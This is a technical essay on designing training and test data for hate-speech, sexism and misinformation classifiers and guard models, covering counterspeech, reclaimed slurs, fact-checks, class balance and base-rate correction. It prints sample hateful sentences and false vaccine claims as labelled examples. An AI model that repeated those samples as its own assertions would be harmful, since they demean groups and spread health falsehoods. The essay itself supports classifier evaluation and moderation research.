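In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built matched pairs of sentences to test misogyny detection in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 pairs, one sentence uses a slur and the other condemns its use, so a rule that flags every slur is right half the time. The best of five simple classifiers judged 92.8% of these sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 81.9% of pairs. It accepted all 72 condemnations and missed 14 of the 72 uses. A large language model got everything right, but the same model had helped write the test.

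They also found a shortcut in an existing dataset whose creators had replaced offensive words with placeholders. The placeholders appeared only in misogynistic comments, so a rule that flagged any comment containing one scored 100% without any training. Developers who hide slurs in their data should use the same placeholder under both labels and include enough benign examples that contain it.

A report of a slur can easily end up in the harmful class, as one of Yadav and Bhardwaj's labels shows. Their main example of a slur used against a woman translates as "She was called" followed by the slur. A witness or a friend could write that sentence without hostility. The language model marked two sentence patterns in this class as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it.

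### News, court records and testimony

Counterspeech rejects the words it repeats, but many other harmless mentions do not. Gligorić and colleagues give journalism, academic work, teaching, legal documents and personal testimony as examples. A court report may have to state exactly what a defendant threatened to do, and adding an opinion would make it worse. If the only benign quotations in a dataset express disapproval, a classifier trained on it could learn to flag such reports.

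Existing labels can introduce the same error. EXIST is a series of competitions in detecting sexism on social media. Its basic "sexist" label covers messages that are sexist themselves, describe a sexist situation or criticise sexist behaviour, according to *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023). A second label separates direct, reported and judgemental messages. *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025) gives an example of a reported message, in which a teacher writes that a young pupil couldn't believe he had lost to a girl. A filter trained on the first label alone would learn to flag the teacher's message. The 2026 competition still used a similar scheme for memes, according to *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026).

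*SWSR* (2021), a Chinese dataset, takes the opposite approach and labels neutral descriptions and testimony as non-sexist. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which covers social media videos, also treats counterspeech and reported sexism as non-sexist but gives each its own label. This scheme suits a harmful-content classifier best because the developer can train on the benign label and still measure how often the classifier flags testimony.

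Correcting old labels may be difficult, because annotators often disagree about a writer's purpose. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports that six annotators per meme reached a kappa of 0.28 on whether a meme was sexist, and about 0.19 on whether its maker expressed sexism or condemned it. A bare majority on the second question is therefore a weak label, and developers should prefer items on which nearly all annotators agree.

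Users sometimes paste in text that someone else wrote, which is another kind of mention. For example, a user might paste a threatening message and ask how to report it to the police. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives each conversation separate labels for harmful intent and harmful content. This example has harmful content but no harmful intent. A guard model that blocked every conversation with harmful content would block the victim's request for help, so the benign class should include threats, abuse and scam messages pasted in by users asking for help.

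### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride or affection. The speaker uses the word instead of mentioning it, so a classifier that has learned to distinguish use from mention may still label it harmful.

Early classifiers seemed to react to particular words. One of the BERT models in HateCheck accepted all 15 reclaimed uses of the b-word but flagged all 47 uses of three anti-gay slurs. The problem persists. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, reports that two toxicity classifiers flagged 7.81% and 31.16% of its harmless examples, with the highest scores for reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song found that GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs.

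*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) suggests that models over-flag these words because most of their training examples come from outsiders. Adding posts by members of the group would help, but annotators may disagree on how to label them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, annotators from the affected communities judged whether a moderation system should report each of 100 posts for each of three slurs, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not. Agreement was low on both questions, with Krippendorff's alpha never above 0.25.

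For posts containing the n-word, the study compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. The average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective therefore scored the posts much as these annotators did when they imagined that an outsider had written them. Only six people annotated these posts, so the estimates are rough.

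One possible solution is to give the classifier information about the author. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to predict from text whether a writer belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then used what it had learned to help detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The result was statistically no better than a strong ordinary classifier. A platform using this method would also be guessing its users' sexual orientation or gender identity, and many users would reasonably object.

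A text-only classifier can still learn the clearer cases, such as a cheerful post about a promotion in which the writer applies a slur to themselves. Posts that are acceptable only from certain authors are better left to human reviewers. Discussions of a slur are easier to classify because they mention the word rather than use it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) includes a post telling straight creators to stop putting a slur in their shows, and labels it as both counterspeech and discussion of the slur.

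Developers cannot obtain these examples for other languages by translation alone. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) kept the counterspeech tests in ten languages but dropped those for reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

### One hateful sentence in four versions

A developer can teach a classifier the difference between endorsing and repeating a hateful sentence by writing four versions of the sentence. Each version should appear both with and without quotation marks.

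| Version | With quotation marks | Without quotation marks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | I just watched "Border Town". Immigrants are vermin. | Immigrants are vermin. | Harmful |
| Quoted with approval | My uncle said it best: "Immigrants are vermin." | My uncle says immigrants are vermin and he's right | Harmful |
| Reported neutrally | The candidate told the rally, "Immigrants are vermin." | The candidate told the rally that immigrants are vermin. | Benign |
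| Quoted to rebut | "Immigrants are vermin"? An immigrant nurse saved my dad's life. | anyone who says immigrants are vermin should meet my dad's nurse | Benign |

Suppose a developer turns each of 1,000 hateful sentences into an assertion, a report and a rebuttal, but leaves out quotations that approve of the sentence. If all the reports and rebuttals use quotation marks and none of the assertions do, the training set has 2,000 examples with quotation marks, all of them benign. The classifier can then learn to treat quotation marks as a sign that a text is benign, and anyone could evade it by adding them to a hateful sentence.

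Adding 1,000 approving quotations with quotation marks breaks that rule but leaves another shortcut, because every example without quotation marks is still harmful. If half of the examples of each version contain quotation marks, as in the table, then 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign examples have them and 1,000 of each do not, so the marks do not predict the label. The first row includes a film title for this reason.

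Other cues should also appear in both harmful and benign examples. Words such as "said" and "claims" should appear in approving quotations as well as in news reports. Some harmful examples should include words of disapproval, such as "They say it's wrong to call immigrants vermin, but somebody has to." Others should be rebuttals that answer an insult to one group with hatred of another.

The label for a neutral report depends on the platform's exceptions for reporting and condemnation. A post may look neutral even when the account publishes only an extremist's speeches, and a classifier that processes one post at a time cannot detect that pattern. For false claims, annotators can similarly record the writer's stance towards the claim.

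As with matched pairs, the developer should keep all versions of a sentence in the same split and score them as a set. On the four examples with quotation marks in the table, a rule that flags "vermin" unless it is inside quotation marks gets three right and misses only the one from the uncle's admirer. Its 75% accuracy could be mistaken for progress, even though the rule would fail every set built this way.

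## Fact-checking and correction of false claims

A fact-check has to repeat the claim it rejects, much as counterspeech repeats an insult, but fact-checks take more knowledge to label. Annotators can recognise "Immigrants are vermin" as an insult without research. To label a post about vaccines, they have to work out which claim it contains, whether the author endorses it, and whether it is false.

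The claim "mRNA vaccines change your DNA" is false because the vaccine's mRNA does not enter the cell nucleus, where the DNA is. Under a policy against false health claims, a post that endorses this claim is harmful and a post that rejects it is benign. A post that endorses the claim "mRNA vaccines change your immune response" is also benign because that claim is true, even though most of its words are the same.

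A claim's accuracy can also change over time. *COVIDLies* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2020) listed common misconceptions about the coronavirus, including that anybody in the United States who wanted a COVID-19 test could get one. That was false in March 2020, but such a claim becomes more accurate as testing expands. Developers should therefore store the date and the evidence with each label.

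### What neutral news leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on false claims about vaccines, labelled harmful, and ordinary news, labelled benign. Including news about vaccines keeps the classifier from treating the word "mRNA" as a sign of harm. But it may still treat the phrase "change your DNA" as one, because that phrase appears almost only in texts that spread or correct the claim that vaccines do this. Without corrections in the training set, the classifier can separate the two classes by whether a text mentions a false claim, and never has to learn whether the text endorses it. This may be why the fake-news classifier that Gligorić and colleagues tested flagged nearly all corrections.

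Twitter made a similar mistake in June 2020, when it put a link to facts about COVID-19 under tweets that mentioned "5G" or "oxygen", including jokes. A conspiracy theory blamed 5G phone networks for the pandemic, but Engadget reported that the link appeared whether or not the tweet's author endorsed the theory. Leskin (2020), in *Twitter has apologized for slapping a COVID-19 label on tweets about 5G*, reported that Twitter blamed an algorithm that prioritised tweets about 5G. A researcher told Leskin that the wrong labels could draw more attention to the theory, and that believers could treat them as evidence of a cover-up.

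### Matching posts to known false claims

Some platforms search for posts that repeat claims fact-checkers have already rated false. The software typically converts each post and claim into a set of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then retrieves the closest matches. A correction shares its subject and most of its words with the false claim, so it is also a close match.

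In *COVIDLies*, the best method for matching tweets to misconceptions was about as likely to find the right misconception when a tweet contradicted it as when a tweet agreed with it. The method ranked the right misconception first for 61.3% of agreeing tweets and for 60.8% of agreeing and contradicting tweets combined, which implies about 60% for contradicting tweets alone.

Research on claim matching often counts a match between a claim and a fact-check of it as correct. In one pair from *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (2025), the first text is a tweet about a homeless couple in California and the second is a fact-check headline, written as a question, about whether the photo shows such a couple. The pair is labelled a match, which is right if the aim is to find the fact-check for a post. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously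 Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) adds a language model that discards unrelated results, but its two labels, relevant and irrelevant, do not record whether the post's author believes the claim. A platform that treats every match as a violation will penalise the fact-checkers who supplied the list of claims.

Matching also misses many falsehoods. Over five days in 2020, Columbia Journalism Review found more than 1,100 posts on Facebook and Instagram containing claims that Facebook's partners had debunked. Fewer than half had a fact-checking label, and some of the unlabelled posts differed only slightly from the original. Accepting looser matches would catch more of these variants, but also more corrections, unless a second step checked the author's stance.

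A wrong match can affect more than one post. According to *Our approach to misinformation*, outside the United States Meta may show a post to fewer people if a partner rates its content false, and may do the same to all posts from accounts that repeatedly share such content. An account that debunks rumours every day would be especially exposed to such errors.

### Datasets that label stance

*COVIDLies* separates a claim from the tweet author's stance towards it. Hossain and colleagues took 86 misconceptions from a Wikipedia article and rewrote each as a plain assertion, such as "Coronavirus is caused by 5G". For each misconception, software selected similar tweets from March and April 2020, up to a planned 100. Medical researchers then labelled each pair of tweet and misconception "agree", "disagree" or "no stance". Four of the researchers labelled a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with a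 kappa of 0.69.

*COVIDLies* has 6,761 pairs. Hossain and colleagues tested systems trained only on other datasets to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The table shows the best system's results.

| Label | Pairs | Share of pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 670 | 9.9% | 63.3% | 30.6% | 41.2 |
| Disagree | 343 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 34.1% | 20.3 |
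| No stance | 5,748 | 85.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 89.0 |

About six in seven tweets the system labelled "disagree" did not contradict the misconception. Always answering "no stance" would have been right 85% of the time, so this failure would not have shown in overall accuracy. These results are from 2020, and current language models are far more capable, but the shortage of tweets that contradict misconceptions is still a problem for anyone who trains on the data.

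A classifier can also learn to predict a tweet's stance from the claim it is paired with. In *COVIDLies*, 65% of the tweets paired with the claim that Democrats were using the virus to harm President Trump agreed with it, while 51% of those paired with the claim that COVID-19 was only as deadly as flu disagreed. A classifier trained on these pairs could often guess the stance without using the tweet's text. To prevent this, the training data needs both endorsements and corrections of each claim.

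Dataset builders may need to search separately for posts that correct false claims. Hou, van der Putten and Verberne (2022) warned in *The COVMis-Stance dataset* that searching Twitter for the titles of false articles tends to retrieve tweets that support them. Their dataset has 2,631 tweets about 111 false or unverified claims, with each tweet labelled "favor", "against" or "neither".

*Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities Using a Novel Twitter Dataset* (Memon and Carley, 2020) introduces CMU-MisCOV19, a dataset of 4,573 tweets sorted into 17 classes, including conspiracy, fake cure and true prevention. Correction and satire have separate classes, so a developer can use the corrections as benign examples and review the satire separately. But the labels do not record which false claim a tweet corrects, so someone would have to find a tweet endorsing the same claim for each correction.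 One annotator labelled all the tweets, and six others labelled 651 of them again. Memon and Carley used the data to compare groups of users and did not report results for a classifier.

In their comparison, users who mostly posted accurate information or corrections used more pronouns and words about family than users who mostly posted misinformation. A classifier trained on the two groups might learn another shortcut, treating a personal story as a sign of accuracy. The harmful class should therefore include false claims told as personal stories, such as a parent's account of a miracle cure.

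People also often find stance hard to judge. One tweet in *COVIDLies* joked that it was good everyone was stocking up on water, since Diet Coke and phone radiation wouldn't kill them first. One annotator thought the tweet agreed that drinking water protects against the virus, and another thought it took no stance. The group settled on no stance because the tweet was sarcastic and did not address protection. In *VaccineLies* (2022), a set of 14,642 tweets about COVID-19 and HPV vaccines, agreement between annotators on stance (kappa) was only 0.63 and 0.67 for the two vaccines.

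### Newer language models

In *MythTriage* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), clinical researchers labeled 310 YouTube videos as supporting, opposing or neither for each of eight myths about opioid addiction. A video can therefore be labeled as opposing one myth and supporting another. GPT-4o, the best of ten language models, had an average F1 across the three labels of 0.82 to 0.87, depending on the myth. A smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 0.60 to 0.78. These averages do not measure how often the models mistook an opposing video for a supporting one, which is the error that would get a correction removed.

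The study also found that, among videos about kratom, a drug that sellers falsely promote as a safe alternative to opioids, 36% supported myths and 22% opposed them. A filter that removed every video mentioning a kratom myth would therefore remove roughly three videos opposing the myths for every five supporting them.

A system that can look things up has an advantage over a classifier that receives only the post. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested language models that write Community Notes, which add context to posts on X. The model is told to identify the author, check for signs of parody and read the replies before it searches for sources that confirm or refute the post. If it can't find enough evidence, it returns no fact-check. Running such a search on every post would be expensive, but a platform could reserve it for posts that a cheaper classifier has matched to a false claim.

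### Corrections that platforms removed

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact posted a TikTok video with advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour" and said automated systems had identified the violation. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) recounts that TikTok rejected an appeal. TikTok reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error only after the charity had published its complaint.

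TikTok had applied its rule on violence, so adding corrections to a misinformation classifier's training data would not have prevented this removal. Fact-checks cover wars, frauds and drugs as well as vaccines, so each classifier needs fact-checks on its own subject among its benign examples.

In August 2021, YouTube penalised a science communicator known as Scientist Mel for medical misinformation over a two-hour video that debunked claims by opponents of vaccines and masks. It rejected her appeal, then admitted the mistake after the case drew attention on Twitter. Techdirt's *Impossibility Of Content Moderation* (2021) suggested that reviewers had skimmed the video and seen the myths without the rebuttals. YouTube did not say whether software or a person had made the first decision.

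Fact-checkers' ratings can also be wrong or disputed. *Facebook versus the BMJ* describes how readers of the medical journal had trouble sharing its investigation of a vaccine trial, or received warnings that it was missing context. The warnings came from a human fact-checker's rating, which the journal contested. A classifier trained on that rating could learn to flag similar medical reporting, so disputed ratings need a second review before developers use them as training labels.

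### One false claim in five versions

A policy might ban endorsing false claims that could lead people to refuse a vaccine or treatment, but allow questions and corrections. The table shows how this policy would apply to the claim that mRNA vaccines change people's DNA.

| Version | Example | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | mRNA vaccines change your DNA. Keep your kids away from them. | Harmful | The author asserts the false claim. |
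| Asked about | My sister says mRNA vaccines change your DNA. Is that true? | Benign | The author wants an answer and does not take a side. |
| Corrected | mRNA vaccines don't change your DNA. The mRNA never gets into the cell nucleus. | Benign | The author rejects the claim and gives an accurate reason. |
| Corrected wrongly | mRNA vaccines don't change your DNA. They contain no genetic material. | Benign | The reason is false, because mRNA is genetic material, but the error is unlikely to put anyone off a vaccine. |
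| Spread as a "debunk" | DEBUNKED: the lie that mRNA vaccines leave your DNA alone. They rewrite it for life. | Harmful | The author asserts the false claim under a misleading heading. |

A post phrased as a question can still endorse a false claim. "Why won't doctors admit that mRNA vaccines change your DNA?" assumes the claim is true, so it belongs with the endorsements. Harmful posts can also contain words such as "debunked", "myth" and "fact check", so these words, like quotation marks, should occur about equally often under both labels.

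Some wrong corrections need a harmful label. "mRNA vaccines don't change your DNA and have no side effects, so ignore any chest pain after a dose" rejects one false claim and makes another that could delay treatment. Labelling each claim separately, as *MythTriage* does, records both the rejection and the new false claim. The post as a whole is harmful if its author endorses any claim that the policy bans.

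People also "correct" claims that are true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines Community Notes that X displayed under posts whose central claim an independent fact-check had judged accurate. It distinguishes notes that call the central claim false from those that correct a minor detail, add context, object to the framing or say the claim is out of date. Only the first kind clearly contradicts the fact-check. Developers who collect Community Notes as benign examples should sort them in a similar way, because a note written as a correction can itself be wrong.

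The grid also applies to requests to an AI model. A nurse's request for a leaflet correcting the myth that the vaccines change DNA is benign. A request for a fake fact-check concluding that they do is harmful, even though it mentions fact-checking and the nurse's request may not.

### When the verdict is cut off

A fact-check often states the claim first and the verdict later. If a link preview shows only the headline, or the classifier accepts only a limited amount of text, the verdict may be missing. The remaining text can be identical to a post that spreads the claim.

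A similar problem arises with video. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of breast-cancer misinformation in TikTok searches, judged each video from the middle one of five screenshots and counted content as misinformation if it "presented, promoted, or endorsed" a false claim. A debunking video that showed the myth halfway through and the correction at the end could easily be counted too.

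In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) gave a language model the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos, either in full or shortened in one of three ways. Of these videos, 64 contained harmful misinformation and 10 were medically sound.

| Text the model received | Misinformation missed (of 64) | Sound videos flagged (of 10) |
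|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 |
| Medical sentences and their surroundings | 9 | 4 |

Shortening the text made the model miss more misinformation and flag fewer accurate videos. The test included only ten accurate videos, so the second effect is uncertain, and one researcher assigned all the labels. The summaries contained less emotional and conversational language, which may have made the false videos seem more credible. Cutting the verdict from a fact-check could easily cause more wrong flags instead, so developers need to test the cuts their own product makes.

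To include fragments in training, a developer can cut full fact-checks at the points where the product cuts them, then have annotators label each fragment without seeing the rest. The label of the full article should not carry over automatically:

- "No, mRNA vaccines don't change your DNA" contains the verdict, so it is benign.
- "Do mRNA vaccines change your DNA?" is also benign, because it only asks.
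- "Fact check: mRNA vaccines change your DNA" has no verdict and could come from a real fact-check or a fake one. It should be labelled unclear.
- "mRNA vaccines change your DNA" is identical to an endorsement. Labelling it benign would teach the classifier to accept the bare claim, so the developer should leave it out of the benign class.

Endorsements in the training data need to be cut off in the same way as fact-checks, so that an unfinished sentence does not predict the label. If a cut removes every sign of the author's stance from a fact-check, the classifier cannot learn to distinguish the fragment from an endorsement with the same wording. The product can fetch the full article for the classifier to score, or supply the publisher's name as a separate input. If neither is possible, the platform can send the post to a reviewer who can open the link.

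## How many harmful and benign examples to include

Labelling a random sample of live traffic would give a training set the same proportions of harmful and benign content as that traffic, but annotators would have to label many examples to find enough harmful ones. At the 2.7% rate that Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, they would have to label about 37,000 posts to find 1,000 harmful ones. Most of the other 36,000 would be easy benign posts about meals, pets or football, which a classifier soon learns to score correctly. Self-harm made up 0.04% of OpenAI's sample of prompts, and at that rate finding 1,000 examples would take 2.5 million labels.

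Developers choose which items to label because a random sample contains few harmful ones. Markov and colleagues combined a random selection with items that their current model scored as likely to be harmful and items that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. About 40% of the items selected this way were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The benign items were also more useful, because many of them were posts that the model had wrongly scored as suspicious. But a dataset built this way differs from live traffic in its share of harmful content and in the kind of benign content it contains.

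### Ways to change the mix

A developer can also change the proportions after labelling. Undersampling discards examples of the more common class, and oversampling repeats examples of the rarer one. Weighting keeps one copy of every example but multiplies the penalty for errors on the rarer class. The table shows each method applied to 100,000 labelled posts, of which 2,700 are harmful.

| Method | Harmful examples | Benign examples | Main drawback |
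|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 2,700 | 97,300 | Most of the training time goes on easy benign posts |
| Undersampling to an even mix | 2,700 | 2,700 | Discards 97% of the benign posts, including most boundary cases |
| Oversampling to an even mix | 2,700, each repeated about 36 times | 97,300 | The classifier may memorise the repeated posts |
| Weighting to an even balance | 2,700, each counting about 36 times | 97,300 | One wrong harmful label counts as much as 36 benign posts |

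Oversampling and weighting give the two classes the same total influence, but they can affect training differently because classifiers usually learn from small batches of examples. If each batch has 32 posts drawn from the natural mix, about four in ten batches contain no harmful post. Weighting makes each harmful post in the other batches count as much as 36 benign ones, which can make training unstable. Oversampling instead spreads the harmful posts across all the batches.

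An even mix of 97,300 different harmful posts and 97,300 benign ones would avoid repeating harmful posts, but finding that many by random sampling would require about 3.6 million labels. Developers who want such a mix usually have to select posts that are likely to be harmful or generate new ones, and both methods can change what the harmful class contains.

### Correcting scores for the base rate

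A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign posts learns that half of all posts are harmful, so its scores are too high for traffic in which 2.7% of posts are harmful. If the proportion of harmful posts is the only difference between the training data and the traffic, a short formula corrects the scores.

The formula uses odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text *x* is harmful are:

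P(harmful | *x*) / P(benign | *x*) = [P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | benign)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

The first factor on the right measures how much more common the text is among harmful items than among benign ones. The second is the odds of harm before anyone reads the text, where *b* is the base rate. Discarding benign posts at random changes the second factor and leaves the first alone. The correction therefore replaces the training odds with the deployment odds:

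true odds = model's odds × (deployment odds / training odds)

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Suppose a model trained on an even mix of harmful and benign posts gives a post a score of 0.90. The odds that the post is harmful are 9 according to the score, compared with base odds of 1 in the training data and 0.027 / 0.973, or about 0.0277, in deployment. The true odds are 9 × 0.0277 = 0.25, a probability of about 20%, so about four in five posts with that score would be harmless. The table shows the same correction for other scores and for a rarer harm.

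| Score from a model trained on an even mix | Chance of harm if 2.7% of traffic is harmful | Chance of harm if 0.1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 0.973 | 50% | 3.5% |
| 0.99 | 73% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 50% |

The correction requires the base rate of live traffic. Labelling a random sample of 5,000 posts would estimate a rate of 2.7% to within about half a percentage point. Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that needs no new labels. As *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes it, the developer starts with the training base rate, corrects the scores of a batch of unlabelled traffic, takes the average corrected score as a new estimate of the base rate, and repeats these steps until the estimate settles. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026)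 warns that the method assumes a reasonably accurate classifier whose scores were correct probabilities under the training mix. When harm is rare, small errors on the many benign posts could easily distort the estimate badly, so the labelled sample is safer.

### Why changing the ratio acts like moving the threshold

The correction multiplies every post's odds of being harmful by the same number, so the posts' ranking doesn't change. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90, for example, become 0.35 and 0.20. For a model that fits the data well, changing only the ratio of harmful to benign examples therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold.

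Elkan's paper also shows that a developer can make a threshold of 0.5 behave like a threshold of *t* by multiplying the number of benign examples by *t* / (1 − *t*). Cutting 97,300 benign posts to 2,700 multiplies their number by about 1/36, which corresponds to a *t* of 0.027. A developer who trains on that even mix and leaves the threshold at 0.5 is in effect flagging every post with more than a 2.7% chance of being harmful. This may wrongly flag a great many benign posts, but raising the threshold would correct that without retraining. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

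The best evidence for this equivalence comes from medicine. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. The training data covered 2,695 patients, of whom 518 had malignant tumours. They trained some models on the data as it was and others after balancing the classes by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples between real ones.

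All the models ranked patients about equally well, giving a patient with a malignant tumour a higher score than one without about 80% of the time. But the models trained on rebalanced data overstated the odds of malignancy by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5. The base-rate formula predicts 4.2, the ratio of benign to malignant cases in the training data.

With a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones, while those trained on rebalanced data caught around 70% and wrongly flagged around 25%. Lowering the original models' threshold to 0.192 gave similar results without retraining. Rebalancing had seemed to help only because 0.5 was a poor threshold for the original models.

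*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews later studies that mostly agree. In one of them, which covered ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, resampling did not systematically improve ranking. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) advises against routine rebalancing when people will use the predicted probabilities. These studies concern patient records, and language models trained on text could behave differently.

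### What adding boundary cases can do

Suppose a classifier scores "Stop calling immigrants vermin" 0.95 and a genuine threat 0.90. Any threshold that catches the threat also flags the counterspeech, and the base-rate correction doesn't change which one scores higher. Adding more benign examples like recipes to the training data is unlikely to change that either, but adding more counterspeech could teach the classifier to rank the threat higher.

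Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples built from templates to about 90,000 public ones. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produced a hateful example when the subject was an ethnic group and a harmless one when it was an object such as a black blanket. On OpenAI's own traffic, the area under the precision-recall curve for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure depends only on how a model ranks items, not on the threshold, so the added data must have improved the ranking. However, the score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093.

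Adding 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic then raised the scores to 0.843 for hate and 0.443 for graphic violence. These additions changed both the size and the content of the dataset, so the experiment cannot show how much each mattered. Volume alone was not enough, however, because performance fell when the researchers added twice as many noisy synthetic examples as they already had labelled ones.

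### When the correction fails

The base-rate correction assumes that the benign class in training resembles benign content in live traffic. Adding boundary cases breaks this assumption, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 harmful posts and 10,000 benign ones, 7,000 of which are boundary cases. A million live posts include 27,000 harmful ones and 973,000 benign ones, of which only 1%, or 9,730, are boundary cases. Suppose also that the classifier can recognise a sensitive topic but can't tell the harmful posts on it from the boundary cases. It gives every post on a sensitive topic a score of 0.59, because 10,000 of the 17,000 such posts in the training set are harmful. The correction turns this score into a 3.8% chance of harm, but the true figure in live traffic is 27,000 out of 36,730, or 74%. The correction goes wrong because it treats 70% of live benign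 posts as boundary cases, as in the training set.

Elkan states the condition that changing the number of benign examples must not change their distribution. A developer who undersamples by discarding recipes and keeping every boundary case violates this condition, though doing so may still be better for training. The developer then needs to recalibrate the scores by fitting a new conversion from scores to probabilities on a labelled random sample of live traffic.

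Synthetic examples can cause the same problem. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested tree-based models on five tabular datasets. After SMOTE balanced the classes, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.090. Applying the base-rate formula gave a gap of 0.096, while recalibrating on held-out data reduced it to 0.026. Liu suggests that SMOTE changed the content of the rarer class as well as its size. Guard-model datasets often contain generated prompts, so developers should not rely on the formula alone.

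Changing the ratio may also do more than shift the scores when data is limited. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, when about 25 of 2,500 patients had a condition, undersampling left about 50 patients in total. Models trained on such small sets often ranked patients worse. In Liu's most unbalanced dataset, undersampling also left about 50 examples, and the gap between predictions and actual frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of that rise to the lack of data, but tested this explanation with a comparison set that was also balanced, so the altered base rate could account for much of the rise.

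A model that is too simple to fit the boundary between harmful and benign content will make some errors, and the ratio influences which ones. A classifier that only counts words can't learn that "kill" is harmless before "process", so it gives "kill" the same weight everywhere. Changing the ratio may change that weight relative to the weights of other words, and therefore how the classifier ranks posts. Elkan describes a more extreme failure in decision trees. If harmful examples are rare, simplifying the tree can reduce it to a single rule that labels everything benign.

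Weighting does not always have the predicted effect either. In a well-fitted model, weighting, oversampling and undersampling should all shift the scores by about the same amount. In Liu's study, however, the average gap was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with weighting, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. The trees may have fitted their training data so closely that extra weight made little difference. Developers should therefore measure the shift on live traffic instead of inferring it from the weights.

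### Experiments on guard models

Few controlled experiments vary only the benign share of a guard model's training data. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) comes closest. It adapted Meta's Llama Guard 3 to prompts from Taiwan, training one version on 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, and another on 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe. These figures imply that both versions had about 1,170 unsafe prompts, while the number of safe prompts fell from about 15,100 to about 1,170.

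| Training mix | False positive rate | Miss rate | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe, 16,267 prompts | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.970 |
| 50% unsafe, 2,336 prompts | 0.9% | 3.8% | 0.950 |

The even mix flagged more safe prompts and missed fewer unsafe ones, as a lower threshold would. If these rates held for a million posts, 2.7% of them harmful, the natural mix would wrongly flag about 6,800 fewer posts than the even mix but miss about 600 more harmful ones. The natural mix also ranked prompts slightly better, perhaps because it had 13 times as many safe examples.

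The differences are too small to settle the question. The test set had only 665 prompts, so the two versions differed by about four false positives and three false negatives. Chu and colleagues also took their safe examples from prompts that automatic screening had scored as low in toxicity. The test prompts came from the same pool, so the low false positive rates may not hold for borderline prompts.

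*StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good verdicts. Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe cases in that stage moved the guard's F1 score by 1.92 points, but by only 0.74 points when training also weighted the classes by their counts. This suggests that weighting can make a guard less sensitive to the ratio, although F1 doesn't show whether false positives or misses changed.

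*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested the mix more systematically, but for a chat model's own refusals. It combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples meant to prevent needless refusals, and chose 1,200 of each. Guard models have a different task, and their operators can adjust the threshold, so this result is weak support for an even mix in guard training.

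The class ratio can also be a poor guide to the false positive rate. In the training data for *HaloGuard 1.0*, harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the examples in Indic languages and 26.7% in a group of mainly European languages. On a separate benchmark, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in the Indic languages and 16.2% in the European group. Something other than the ratio must explain most of this difference, although the developers attribute the Indic result to the small share of harmful examples. The share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was even lower, at 25.4%, but the false positive rate there was 22.5%.

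### Proportions in published datasets

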